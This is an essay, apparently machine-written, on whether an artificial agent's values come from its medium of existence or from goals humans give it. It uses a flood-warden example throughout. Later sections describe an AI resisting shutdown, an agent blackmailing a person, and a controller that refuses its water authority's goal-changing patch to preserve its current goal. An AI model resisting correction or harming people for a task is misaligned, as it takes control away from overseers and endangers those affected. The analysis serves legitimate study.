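# Whether an artificial agent's values would come from its medium of existence or from the human goals it inherits

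## What it means for a medium to shape values

People who study the future of artificial intelligence disagree about where an artificial agent's values would come from. One view is that they come from whatever humans put in: the goals a programmer writes, the text a system learns from, or the brain that somebody copies. Another is that they depend mostly on how the agent exists, so that an agent with no body to feed and no single life to lose would stop caring about people, or never start, however human its origins. The dispute draws on ethics, philosophy of mind, robotics and economics, and participants often use the same words to mean different things.

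Suppose a flood warden wants the people of her valley not to drown. A laboratory scans her brain finely enough to reproduce its working structure in a computer, and the resulting mind, an *upload* (also called a whole brain emulation), wakes with her memories and presumably her wish. The water authority also installs a *language model*, an AI system that learns to predict text and then usually gets further training to act as an assistant or agent. When asked, this model answers that it wants nobody to drown. On the same night, all three would close the same gates. It is much less clear that they would still agree twenty years later, when the warden has grown old, the upload has run as four hundred copies, and the model's owner has retrained it several times.

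### Wanting something for its own sake

A *final value* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental value* is something it pursues because that serves another goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) separates the two by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that their needs be met, and if we keep asking why, we eventually reach something that is just good. The same questions can be asked about the warden's motives. She closes the gates to keep water out of the lower town, and she wants the water out so that nobody drowns. If she has no further reason, the safety of those people is a final value of hers. If she adds that she would lose her job over a drowning, their safety is at least partly an instrumental value.

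The encyclopedia entry is about what is good, whereas the dispute over artificial agents is about what they would pursue, and an agent can pursue something worthless for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an agent whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. One reason to prefer "final" to the more familiar "intrinsic" is that some philosophers reserve "intrinsic" for value that depends on a thing's internal properties, as Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) explain in *A Distinction in Value*. The warden may care about her neighbours as ends partly because they are *her* neighbours, which is a fact about their relation to her.

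A new medium can change an agent's instrumental values without changing its final ones. The economist Robin Hanson suggests in *Anissimov On Ems* that uploads might take less care to protect nature, because its destruction would not threaten their survival. If a forest warden protected the forest only because she needed air and food, an upload of her could stop protecting it and still have the same final values. But if she loved the forest for itself and the upload does not, a final value has changed. Bostrom makes a similar point about survival. Software that can make exact duplicates of itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, so an upload may be indifferent to being switched off simply because it has a backup.

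### Four senses of "medium"

In the narrowest sense, the medium is the *substrate*, the physical material that runs a mind, such as neurons or silicon. If the warden's upload runs on a computer that also simulates her body, her kitchen and her need for sleep, the material has changed but her daily life has not. Whether this change alone could alter what she wants depends on whether values belong to a mind's *functional organisation*, the pattern of causes and effects among its parts, regardless of what the parts are made of.

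An agent that loses its simulated body no longer gets hungry or feels cold water fill its boots. Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, is concerned with the medium in this sense, as the body through which an agent experiences the world. He adds that, for his argument, perceiving the world as if one had a body is equivalent to having one, so a simulated body counts. "Body" can mean several things. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a classification by Tom Ziemke that ranges from structural coupling, where an agent and its surroundings act on each other, to organismic embodiment and to social embodiment through interaction. A chatbot arguably has some social embodiment but no organismic embodiment.

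An artificial body need not copy a mammal's. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), battery depletion or sensor damage could play the regulating role that bodily states play in animals, provided engineers build these variables into the control architecture rather than only describing them in text. A falling charge that slows the controller and reorders its priorities is closer to hunger than a line in a model's input that reads "battery at 4%", which only supplies information.

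The agent's conditions of life are a separate factor: whether its death is permanent, and whether anyone can copy, pause or edit it. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) treats mortality, the constant possibility that self-maintenance will fail, as part of having a body. But an agent can have one without the other. A robot with a nightly backup has a body but is not very mortal, while a bodiless upload on a single machine with no backup could easily die for good. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) contrasts humans with language models on this point. Combining parts of different human selves, or copying one and altering each copy, would violate what people mean by a self, but a language model's self, if confined to a single conversation, can be combined, copied and edited like a piece of text.

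Developers already raise these conditions with their models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic intends for its model Claude. One passage, quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, discusses how Claude should feel about losing its memory when a conversation ends, running as many instances in parallel, and its possible retirement.

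In its loosest sense, an agent's medium is the competition it faces. In *Anissimov On Ems*, Hanson lists drawbacks that people would see in a world of uploads, including that someone might alter the uploads' minds to favour work over leisure, or to accept more inequality and workplace domination. Copying could shift the population's values in this way without changing any individual upload's mind. If an employer who needs a thousand flood wardens copies the ones who never ask for Sunday off, the population's values will have shifted after a few rounds. Humans compete too, but employers can't quickly turn one successful worker into a thousand.

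A person can think silicon is irrelevant to an agent's values and still expect competition among copies to gradually make agents less kind. Anyone who says that "the medium" shapes values should therefore specify whether they mean the silicon or the competition.

### Three ways to come by values

An upload, a digital mind made from a human template, would get its values by copying. Bostrom argues that it might keep the template's motives, perhaps even after its intelligence is enhanced, and calls this predictability through inheritance. He warns that uploading, or later operation and enhancement, could easily corrupt those values. Nobody has uploaded a person, so claims about uploads are predictions.

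A language model gets its values, if that is the right word, in two stages. It first learns to predict a vast amount of text by people who had bodies and expected to die. Some of the text reflects good character and some reflects dishonesty, and a model at this stage can continue either. In the second stage, people or other models judge its answers, and training makes the approved kind more likely. According to Askell and colleagues, their document plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour. Human concern thus reaches the model through descriptions and judgements of conduct, though the model has no human brain. Anthropic seems to think the result is neither a science-fiction robot nor a digital human, and The Decoder reports that the company wants Claude to see itself as neither.

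People disagree about how much the route to an agent's values matters. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution* expects a splendid future if they upload themselves and then cautiously become smarter, but does not extend that hope to Claude, which they call "a bizarre alien mind with crazily alien preferences".

The third kind of agent is a designed learner. Its designers build in a reward, a signal computed from the agent's situation, and the agent learns to act in ways that increase it. They could tie the reward to the water level in the valley, to the agent's own battery, or to both. Some researchers would deliberately build in needs because they think care grows out of homeostasis, the process of keeping internal variables such as energy within a workable range. Sarma and Hay (2016) propose a related starting point in *Mammalian Value Systems*. Their agent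 would begin with a rough, uncertain model of human values and refine it by watching people. They divide human values into mammalian values, human cognition, and several millennia of social and cultural evolution. The mammalian part is based on seven emotional systems that the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and his co-author Lucy Biven identify across mammals, including care, play, and panic or grief.

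The three agents differ in which of these parts they inherit. The upload receives all of them at once. The language model gets culture's written record, including much writing about care and grief, but not the brain systems that produced those feelings. The designed learner gets whichever parts its designers choose and manage to specify.

### When a person is an ordinary object

The usual fear is that an agent without human needs would treat people as *ordinary objects*, things that enter its plans only as a means, an obstacle or a resource. A replacement test can check for this. It replaces a person in the agent's plan with an inert object that is exactly as useful and as troublesome for everything the agent wants, apart from how things go for that person, and checks whether the plan changes. Without that exception, the test couldn't be applied to an agent that wants its neighbour to live,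 since no inert object could be as useful for that goal as the living neighbour.

Suppose a man is asleep in the dry channel below a sluice, and opening the sluice at once would save the turbines. The warden waits and sends someone to wake him. If a crate were there instead, she would open the sluice. An indifferent controller might also wait for the man, because his death would bring an inquiry that would take it off the job. The test must therefore compare the man with a crate whose loss would trigger the same inquiry. If the controller waits just as long for that crate, the man is an ordinary object to it, even though it does him no harm. The test also allows for degrees, since an agent may give up a turbine for a stranger but refuse to give up the power station.

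Cruz argues that collaboration requires agents to acknowledge one another as "noteworthy beyond merely being objects or obstacles in the environment". But collaboration alone does not show that an agent values its partners for their own sake. Bostrom describes an agent that wants only to calculate more decimals of pi and cooperates with humans as long as that helps it do so. It would stop cooperating once destroying them would yield more decimals. If equally productive machinery replaced its human partners, its plans would not change.

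Someone who hates the sleeping man and wants him to drown has no use for a crate, so the plan changes in a way that reveals the malice. Indifference leaves the plan unchanged. Sarma and Hay see the real danger in indifference rather than in the malevolent machines of film. In their example, a domestic robot correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious, does not recognise what the animal means to the family, and serves it for dinner.

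That robot could have gone wrong in two ways, and the remedy depends on which. If it aimed at whatever the family values but did not know that they loved the cat, telling it would save the cat. If it only ever aimed at nutritious meals, telling it would help it talk about cats but would not change what it cooked. The agent therefore needs correct beliefs before anyone runs the replacement. An agent can also understand people well without caring about them, as a competent fraudster does.

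The test also leaves open whether the agent feels anything. Bostrom objects to calling an AI's instrumental goals "drives" because the word suggests a felt tug; people reliably file tax returns without a drive to do so. An agent might pursue its final goals without feeling such a tug either. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), most participants favoured the view that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle, but that does not settle which systems would have it. *Alignment Is Not Enough* reports the philosopher David Chalmers's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot show whether a language model is conscious. Researchers can still make progress on what an agent plans to do without knowing whether it is conscious. Anyone who thinks concern for people requires feeling can restate that view as a prediction that agents that feel nothing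 will not keep making sacrifices for people over time.

### The strong claim, the weak claim and the denial

The strong claim is that the medium determines an agent's final values, whatever values the agent started with. The weak claim is that the medium changes those values to some extent, so two agents that start with the same values will come to differ if they exist in different media. The opposing view is that final values stay the same across media, and a different medium changes only the means an agent uses to pursue them.

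| Agent | Strong claim | Weak claim | Denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Even after a perfect copy, concern for people gives way to whatever the new conditions favour | Concern survives but changes where it leaned on hunger, ageing or a single life | Concern stays, unless copying or later editing damages it |
| Language model | Models with different training come to want similar things once they act for long periods | Trained concern is real but patchy, and weakest where human text presupposes a body | The model keeps whatever values training gave it, humane or otherwise |
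| Designed learner | Learners with the same body and needs converge, whatever their designers reward | The reward sets the direction and the needs bend it | The reward decides, and the body affects only skill |

The strong claim need not lead to pessimism. Cruz holds a view close to it about the body, and concludes that genuinely intelligent machines would have to be embodied and so would vary in their values no more than humans do. Denying the strong claim does not imply that an agent would be kind, since bad values would transfer as faithfully as good ones. The denial also differs from the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

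The weak claim, that a being's medium has some influence on its values, is the easiest to believe and the hardest to refute. McKeown, a University of Oxford author who writes on the moral status of synthetic beings, argues that a being's bodily form shapes its options, preferences and values, and few people would insist that it has no influence. The weak claim is informative only if it specifies which value changes, in which direction and by roughly how much. For example, someone could predict that an upload will accept more risk to bystanders after a decade of safe backups, and estimate how much more.

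Two comparisons could in principle separate the positions. If agents start with the same values in different media, the denial predicts that they will end with the same values. If they start with different values in the same medium, the strong claim predicts that their values will converge. The designed learner complicates the test, because a designer who ties reward to battery charge chooses a goal and a bodily need at once. The test is fair only when the reward conflicts with what the body needs, as when the robot is rewarded for waking the man in the channel but doing so would use up the last of its charge.

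## The argument that caring requires having something to lose

The most developed case for the strong claim has little to do with silicon. It begins with the fact that living things die unless they keep working at staying alive, and it treats every kind of concern, including the warden's for her neighbours, as an outgrowth of that fact. Philosophers, neuroscientists and roboticists have all contributed parts of it. Put in order, the parts make this argument:

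1. A living thing has to keep acting in order to go on existing.
2. Some states of the world are therefore good or bad *for it*, whether or not anybody else has an opinion about them.
3. Concern for others grows out of this concern for oneself.
4. A machine that does not have to act to go on existing has no *stakes*: it stands to lose or gain nothing itself. So it has no source of concern.
5. People would therefore be ordinary objects to such a machine.

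Hardly anyone defends all five claims. Some who accept the first two need a further premise to reach the third, and others accept the fourth but deny the fifth. The fourth also doesn't follow from the third, because even if all the concern we know of grew out of staying alive, concern might have other possible sources.

### Metabolism and giving a damn

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the first two premises their classic form in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). A stone lasts by keeping the same matter, whereas an organism constantly exchanges matter with its surroundings and lasts only because this turnover, its metabolism, rebuilds the conditions for its own continuation. It doesn't depend on any particular atoms, but it always needs some. As Di Paolo explains in *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, this need sorts the world into what matters for the organism's survival and what doesn't,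 and Jonas therefore sees metabolism itself as "a centre of concern". Movement adds desire and fear, because an animal that has to cross a distance to reach its food has time to want what it doesn't have and fear what hasn't happened yet.

Jonas thought that a goal-seeking machine lacks all this. Its maker gives it its purposes, and its constitution stays the same even when it fails to achieve them, as when a controller lets the valley flood.

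John Haugeland, a philosopher of mind, reached a similar view in his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", where he complained that computers don't give a damn. According to *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, he reasoned that computers have no sense of self, and so no sense that experience could diminish or enlarge them. Some stories only make sense to a reader who knows what guilt, shame or embarrassment does to a person, and Haugeland argued that someone translating such a story into German would have to grasp why it was embarrassing. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) revisits the essay with language models in mind, and treats "giving a damn", which includes being able to take responsibility, as a condition of understanding anything.

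This is a claim about understanding, and it would take a further argument to show how a machine would treat people. The translation example is also weaker now that language models translate embarrassing stories competently, because the skill no longer separates translators who care from those who don't. Haugeland's defenders can say that the models translate without understanding, but they would then need evidence other than the quality of the German.

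### Inner stand-ins for natural selection

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces how evolution led from a bare need to metabolise to something as specific as disgust at a bitter berry. Like Jonas, he starts from organisms as self-producing (*autopoietic*) systems. An organism takes in food, oxygen or sunlight, uses them to build and repair itself, and expels the waste. The process is precarious, since an interruption kills the organism. Unlike a river, which does nothing about a drought, a thirsty animal looks for a water hole and a plant grows its roots deeper.

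An animal that dies of poison cannot learn from it, so evolution has given animals inner mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can kill them. Donald Campbell, who founded evolutionary epistemology, called these *vicarious selectors* because they select among actions in place of natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Later selectors stand in for earlier ones, as when pain warns of injury and the thought of thorns warns of pain. Heylighen identifies the cell membrane, which lets food in and keeps toxins out, as the most primitive selector, and feelings, beliefs and social norms as the most abstract. The selectors work side by side on different parts of a problem and over different spans of time, and nothing combines them into a single score.

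In his view, AI systems have no such layers. A data centre consumes electricity and sheds heat, but its staff manage that flow, and it plays no part in the model's decisions. If the power fails, the model stops. It exists to produce answers rather than to produce itself, and users supply its goals. Heylighen therefore says that language models have "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values". They pick up human values from text, but those values lack the persistence and force that an animal's values get from its body. He doubts that a robot body would help much, since it is mostly hard, inert material and needs only to be recharged.

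His account supports the third premise less well than the first two. He writes that natural selection promotes selfishness. At the most basic level, an organism cares about its own survival and its offspring's, and sees others first as competitors. He traces dominance hierarchies, wars and coups to the same source. Having something to lose therefore explains cruelty at least as easily as kindness. A hungry tiger has plenty to lose, and it would eat the man asleep in the channel. In *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024) raise a similar worry about machines that come to have intentions. Those intentions might favour human interests no more than human intentions have favoured outsiders, other species or the planet.

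Jonas doesn't supply the missing step either. Di Paolo points out that Jonas's argument is firm for metabolism but only intuitive for the forms of life that came later. It leaves open whether values such as sex and the care of offspring ultimately derive from metabolism, and whether evolution can originate values or only shape an existing concern. The third premise needs answers to these questions, because a parent's care for a child is the obvious link between looking after oneself and looking after others.

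### Robots with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, turned the argument into a design proposal. AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio ask whose goals those are. They want the agent to have a goal of its own, self-preservation, that takes priority over the others, as it does in organisms whose survival depends on homeostasis. Such a robot would have a vulnerable body and regulate its own internal condition, so what happened to it would matter to it in a way that an objective set from outside does not.

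According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they thought a very intelligent robot with feelings would not be a menace as long as it also had empathy, meaning access to the feelings of others. They proposed two rules for robots: feel good, and feel empathy. The second rule would be unnecessary if having stakes were enough to make a robot care about other people.

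In a later article with eight co-authors (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023), both men object that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising and displaying emotions and has left out affect, the part where something feels good or bad to the agent. They think this promotes "sociopathic behaviors", and conclude that preventing them requires an AI that is artificially vulnerable as well as fully empathic. On this view, having something to lose is necessary for caring but not sufficient.

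### Why a mortal agent would keep its options open

In 2025 Christov-Moore and Damasio tried again with eight co-authors. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* attempts to show how a vulnerable body could lead an agent to care for others, in steps that an engineer could build. It uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward.

The argument starts from the premise that an embodied agent is part of its own environment. Its sensors, motors and policy (the rule by which it picks actions) are parts of the world, so events can change them. In an ordinary simulation, most of the agent is outside the world it acts in, so nothing in that world can blur its vision or weaken its arm. Being susceptible to such changes lets an embodied agent adapt more deeply, but it also makes the agent vulnerable, because some changes leave it with fewer ways to recover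 from the next one.

Irreversibility comes in degrees, which the paper ties to the time and energy it would take to undo a change. Putting the lid back on a glass jar takes little of either, while restoring a smashed jar takes far more. Death is the limiting case, a terminal state from which no action leads anywhere else. Agents in simulations often die in name only, because the experimenter resets the world and the agent tries again, but a mortal agent gets no reset. It drifts towards death unless it continually works to stay away.

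No agent can list in advance everything that might kill it. The paper's proposed solution is a general one: keep as many futures as possible within reach and under control. The measure of this is *empowerment*. For an agent in state *s*, looking a fixed number of steps ahead, the usual information-theoretic definition is:

E(s) = max [ H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s) ]

Here A is a sequence of actions, S′ is the situation the agent ends up in, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how varied the outcomes are, and the second measures how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once we know the agent's actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among the available sequences. The result is the most information the agent's actions could carry about its future.

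If a robot on the sluice has four possible sequences of moves, and each reliably leads to a different arrangement of the gates, its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If rust jams the mechanism so that the four sequences lead to only two arrangements, its empowerment falls to 1 bit. If the robot is wrecked, every action has the same result and its empowerment is zero. Empowerment measures only the variety that the agent controls, so it is also zero for a robot that the river has carried off. There may be a hundred places where that robot could wash up, but its motors can't affect which one it reaches.

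An agent that maximises this quantity will avoid death even if nobody adds a penalty for dying. It will also avoid traps that would leave it alive but without options. How cautious it is depends on how far ahead it looks, since keeping options open for the next minute may call for different actions from keeping them open for a decade. But a drive to keep many futures within reach and under control could also fairly be described as a drive for power, so a lot depends on how the agent comes to take other people into account.

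### From open options to other people

The paper gives more than one reason an agent might care about others, and the simplest is that others are useful. They can widen or narrow the range of futures an agent can reach. For example, it takes two wardens to work gates at opposite ends of the valley, so each has a reason to keep the other able to act. The paper argues that exploiting others for a short-term gain often backfires, because it narrows the range of futures open to everyone, including the exploiter.

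The paper itself, though, describes the other agent's capacities as "instrumentally valuable" on this account. Under the replacement test, if a second motor could do the colleague's work at the far gate, it could replace the colleague without changing the plan. The reasoning also depends on how much the agents need one another. A machine that could run the whole valley alone would lose few options when the last warden left. An agent that reasons this way also has reason to want others to remain controllable as well as intact, both of which the paper mentions, and people are less controllable when they can refuse orders.

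A second route to care depends on where an agent draws the boundary of its self. If the agent is part of the world it is trying to predict, that boundary isn't fixed in advance. The agent may come to model whatever reliably moves in step with it as an extension of itself. The paper compares this to the way social animals quickly identify with others that mimic or synchronise with them, and describes a "slippery slope" from coordination to care, in which looking after oneself gradually comes to include looking after one's partners.

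This is more promising, because the partner's condition is now directly part of what the agent is trying to protect. But it is strange to make moral concern depend on being a predictable partner. A well-maintained turbine is more predictable than most people. The man asleep in the channel isn't coordinating with anyone, and the people who most need a flood warden (infants, drunks, the confused) make poor partners.

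The remaining route is *affective coupling*, in which another's distress disturbs the agent's own balance, so that it has to relieve the distress to restore itself. That would plausibly change what the agent does about the sleeping man. But the change would come from the coupling, and the need for survival would only give the coupling something to act on. The paper itself cites simulations in which agents with needs of their own did not help a partner until that link was in place, so somebody or something still has to add the link to an agent that has something to lose.

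### Indifferent and dangerous, or empty and harmless

People who agree that today's machines have nothing to lose disagree about whether this is frightening or reassuring. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* treats it as a reason for concern. It concedes that an agent built to persist might resist being switched off or corrected, but suggests that agents powerful enough to reshape the world, with no stake in it, may be the greater danger. An agent that has never had anything to lose hasn't learned from experience that some things cannot be undone, so it lacks the wariness of drastic gambles that such experience should teach. The paper also warns that if AI becomes very capable before it faces the conditions that all living things share, its motives may be so alien that people can't make sense of them.

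Heylighen infers nearly the opposite. He argues that the desire to dominate comes from a long history of competing for resources, which language models don't have. Developers and users keep the systems that are useful, which makes them submissive and, if anything, too eager to please. Without values of its own, a model has no motive to enslave or exterminate anyone. He thinks people should worry more about chatbots that encourage users' delusions.

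Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, had similarly argued that systems which don't produce themselves "have no motivation at all, no goals of their own". He disputes a well-known argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a machine told to fetch coffee will stop people switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Bruiger replies that the machine would do this only if someone had also told it to let nothing obstruct the task. If people ordered a chess computer to take over the internet to play better chess, the result might be a catastrophe, but he would blame an insane human decision. He worries instead about a machine with something to lose, which would have self-preservation as its final goal and could decline a request to fetch coffee. On his account, people would have to negotiate with the vulnerable robots that Man and Damasio want to build.

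The two sides disagree about the fifth premise. Nothing can be an ordinary object to a system that has no plans, and Heylighen and Bruiger think that a machine without stakes has no plans of its own. The question is whether such a machine can do serious harm by carrying out someone else's plans.

In Heylighen's own example, a user who is about to lose his job asks an AI system for help, and the system digs up incriminating evidence about his boss to blackmail her. Heylighen expects guardrails, meaning trained refusals, to prevent obvious cases like this one. But the example still suggests that a system can treat a person as a mere obstacle without any wish to survive. Bruiger's missing step is also easy to supply, since a company more or less does so when it trains an agent to finish its tasks despite setbacks.

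So an agent with nothing to lose lacks one motive for harm, which is competition for food and rank. It could still harm people who get in the way of a goal it inherited from humans. Heylighen accepts that this is what remains of the alignment problem. He thinks it is manageable, partly because of his separate argument against the orthogonality thesis.

### Must the stakes be felt?

The second premise, that some states are good or bad for the organism, may mean that the organism feels them as good or bad, or only that it regulates itself to reach some states and avoid others. Heylighen does not distinguish the two. For him, to feel something is to experience a situation as affecting one's own life, and a prompt cannot affect a language model in that way. The model may write that a message makes it anxious, but the message does not change its weights or affect other users' conversations, and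 deleting the chat removes all trace of the upset.

In a passage that Nerdist quotes from their conclusion, Man and Damasio suggest that homeostatic robots might gain from "acting as if they have feeling" even if they never achieve full inner experience. Homeostatic regulation would be enough to produce the better behaviour they hope for.

*Functional Emotion Without Character*, a preprint of September 2026, separates the two questions and then asks what kind of regulation would count. It contrasts a falling charge with a line of text reporting one. One objection is that if a causal role is what makes something an emotion, it shouldn't matter which of the two plays that role. The paper replies that its condition doesn't depend on the medium. The variable must be non-optional and must affect whether the agent can carry on. A model can ignore a line of text about its battery, a later line can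 contradict it, and an operator's standing instructions can override it, but the agent can't ignore or override a flat battery. A text-based loop that bound the agent just as tightly would also meet the condition.

This makes the argument much less about bodies. A program might have to pay for its own computing time, track its balance, change its priorities as the money runs low, and stop for good when the money is gone. It would have no body in the usual sense, but it would seem to meet the requirement for caring. Heylighen would presumably disagree, since he already thinks that a robot with a battery falls far short of an organism's network of hormones, cells and tissues. The disagreement is about how complex the regulation has to be, and neither side has proposed a threshold.

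According to the paper, having something to lose does not guarantee that an agent's values will be compatible with ours, and a self-preserving system can be dangerous. Self-regulation makes an emotional state the agent's own, but a simple robot that regulates itself in this way still has no history. To have anything like a stable character, an agent also needs continuity over time and a model of itself that connects its past to lasting commitments. Continuity without stakes is not enough either, since the paper says it would produce only a database.

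If regulation alone were enough, however, the second premise would be very easy to satisfy. A phone that dims its screen when its battery falls to ten per cent is protecting its own continued operation, and hardly anyone thinks it cares about anything. Requiring feeling excludes the phone, but nobody knows how to check whether a machine feels.

The argument would not automatically exclude machines. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel argue that consciousness can arise in very different materials. They conservatively estimate that the universe has held or will hold at least a thousand species capable of complex cooperation and communication. Those species probably differ a good deal in their chemistry, and it would be an odd coincidence if only the ones built like us were conscious. Pober and Schwitzgebel see no good evidence that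 current technology has produced a conscious machine, but they don't rule out a future one. They also grant that a precisely humanlike mind may need something like human biology. If so, a machine could have felt stakes that are nothing like ours, and humans and the machine might find it hard to share each other's fears.

### Where values came from and what they need now

Even a correct account of how concern arose might not establish what it depends on today. Di Paolo notices this kind of ambiguity in Jonas's account, where later forms of life sometimes go beyond earlier ones and sometimes rely on them "constitutively and not in a historical sense only". If care for others relies on metabolism only historically, it began with metabolism but might now survive without it. If it relies on metabolism constitutively, it stops when metabolic need stops. The fourth premise requires the constitutive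 reading, but most of the evidence from evolution supports only the historical one.

Suppose the warden learns she will die in two weeks. She has almost nothing left to lose, yet it would be surprising if she stopped caring whether the lower town flooded and its people drowned. This counts against a crude version of the premise, in which an agent's concern rises and falls with its own prospects. A defender can answer that her body is still working to stay alive, and that her heart still races with dread at the thought of the flood. No human case can settle whether caring requires such a body, because every human who cares about anything has one.

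Heylighen's account could also support a different answer, because a vicarious selector works without the death it stands in for. An animal spits out a bitter berry whether or not it is poisonous, and would do so even where nothing is poisonous. Heylighen also describes the training of AI systems as vicarious selection, and text generation too, because the model picks each word from many candidates. If a vicarious selector can guide an animal when its life isn't at risk, it is hard to see why a trained one couldn't guide a machine that has no life to risk. Heylighen can reply that the machine's selectors stand in for what its users want and have nothing to do with its own survival. That is true, but its users may want nobody to drown.

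*Functional Emotion Without Character* argues against dismissing a machine's values as second-hand, since no human develops values without being taught either. By its test, a value should shape what the agent notices, plans and does, survive changes in how a situation is presented, persist when nobody is there to approve, and fit with the agent's other commitments. Experiments on trained models could then support or refute Heylighen's claim that acquired preferences do not persist.

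Animals and machines differ in what keeps a stand-in accurate. A stand-in can mislead, as when a sweet fruit turns out to be poisonous, and natural selection removes the animal lineages that make such mistakes systematically. A language model's developers correct it by retraining when they notice a bad habit. A company can stop doing this or start rewarding something else, but an animal lineage can't opt out of natural selection.

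## The argument that goals do not depend on the medium

If a company can train a machine towards one goal this year and another next year, then neither the machine's material nor its lack of a body seems to determine its goals. People who deny that the medium shapes final values start from this point. They make two arguments, which are easy to confuse. One is about which goals an intelligent agent could have, and the other is about why an agent would keep a goal it already has.

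### Almost any goal, at any level of intelligence

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom usually is quoted as stating it, holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. For example, a hydrologist who knows exactly how a river behaves could use that knowledge to keep a town dry or to flood it, and the calculations would be much the same.

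He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. If he was right, an agent could learn every fact about human suffering and still do nothing about it. This would answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out that people matter and would then care about them. Bostrom gives three ways the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves. The agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override those beliefs. It might be highly intelligent without having them. Or someone might build a powerful planner so alien that nothing inside it corresponds to what we call beliefs and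 desires.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in any richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit called this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still pursue his preference very competently, and competence is what matters for predicting what a powerful machine will do.

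Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, stated the thesis less cautiously when he asked the economist Bryan Caplan which parts of the case for worrying about AI Caplan rejected. Yudkowsky's version included the claims that AIs are not automatically nice and that moral internalism (roughly, the view that judging something right by itself supplies a motive to do it) is false. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest too full of jargon to judge. Bostrom's version is easier to defend because it is compatible with moral internalism. Even if a full grasp of the moral facts would motivate anyone who had it, an agent could plan extremely well and still lack whatever faculty that grasp requires.

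### What the thesis leaves open

The thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones people are likely to build. Bostrom says in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal, such as respect for humans, might be very hard in practice. He suspects it would be technically easier to build one that cares only about the decimals of pi.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't mention the medium, so it could be true together with the strong claim that bodies determine values. Suppose every agent with a hungry body came to want food above everything else, and every agent without one came to want something different, regardless of intelligence. Agents with the same goal could still differ freely in intelligence, so the thesis would still hold.

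Bostrom expects an agent's history to affect what it is likely to want. He wouldn't be surprised if an intelligent alien cared about food, temperature, injury and its offspring, since it would presumably have evolved, and a social alien might also resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things even slightly. Bostrom thus agrees with Jonas and Heylighen on quite a lot, because he treats a past of bodily need as a good predictor of bodily motives. But he rejects the idea that motives can come only from such a past.

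So orthogonality leaves open whether an agent keeps the goals it starts with. A flood controller might begin with a sincere goal of keeping people alive, then spend thirty years without a body or a single life to lose. Defenders of the view that goals do not depend on the medium need the second argument to show that this goal would survive.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced systems will protect their *utility functions*, the rules by which they score how desirable each outcome is. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The altered agent would work against everything the original wanted, so the original has a strong reason to prevent the change.

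The reasoning fits in one line. Let U be the agent's present utility function and U′ the one on offer. The agent accepts U′ only if

E[U | switch to U′] > E[U | keep U]

where E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. U appears on both sides. The agent will predict how it would behave with the new goal, but it scores that behaviour by the goal it has now.

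Suppose a flood controller's goal is for as many people as possible to survive. It expects 200 people to be in danger over the next decade, and it expects to save 180 of them if it keeps this goal. The water authority offers a patch that would change its goal to generating electricity. With the patch, it would hold back more water for the turbines, raising output from 500 to 900 gigawatt-hours but saving only 120 people. The patched controller would prefer this outcome, but the controller refuses the patch because it judges the choice by its current goal, and fewer people would survive.

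Suppose the authority upstream will share its river gauge data only if it can verify that keeping agreements is one of the controller's final goals. With that data the controller would save 190 people, or 95 per cent, instead of 180, so it accepts the condition. From then on it really does value keeping agreements, perhaps even when breaking one would save somebody.

This second change is what Bostrom calls social signalling. He says an agent may also deliberately change its final goals to please or frustrate others who care what those goals are, to become compassionate because it already wants to be, or to save memory by deleting part of its utility function. Omohundro adds the case of an agent that makes itself value revenge to deter attackers, and the odd case of one whose utility function refers to its own contents. All of these fit the inequality, because each change serves the agent's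 old goal.

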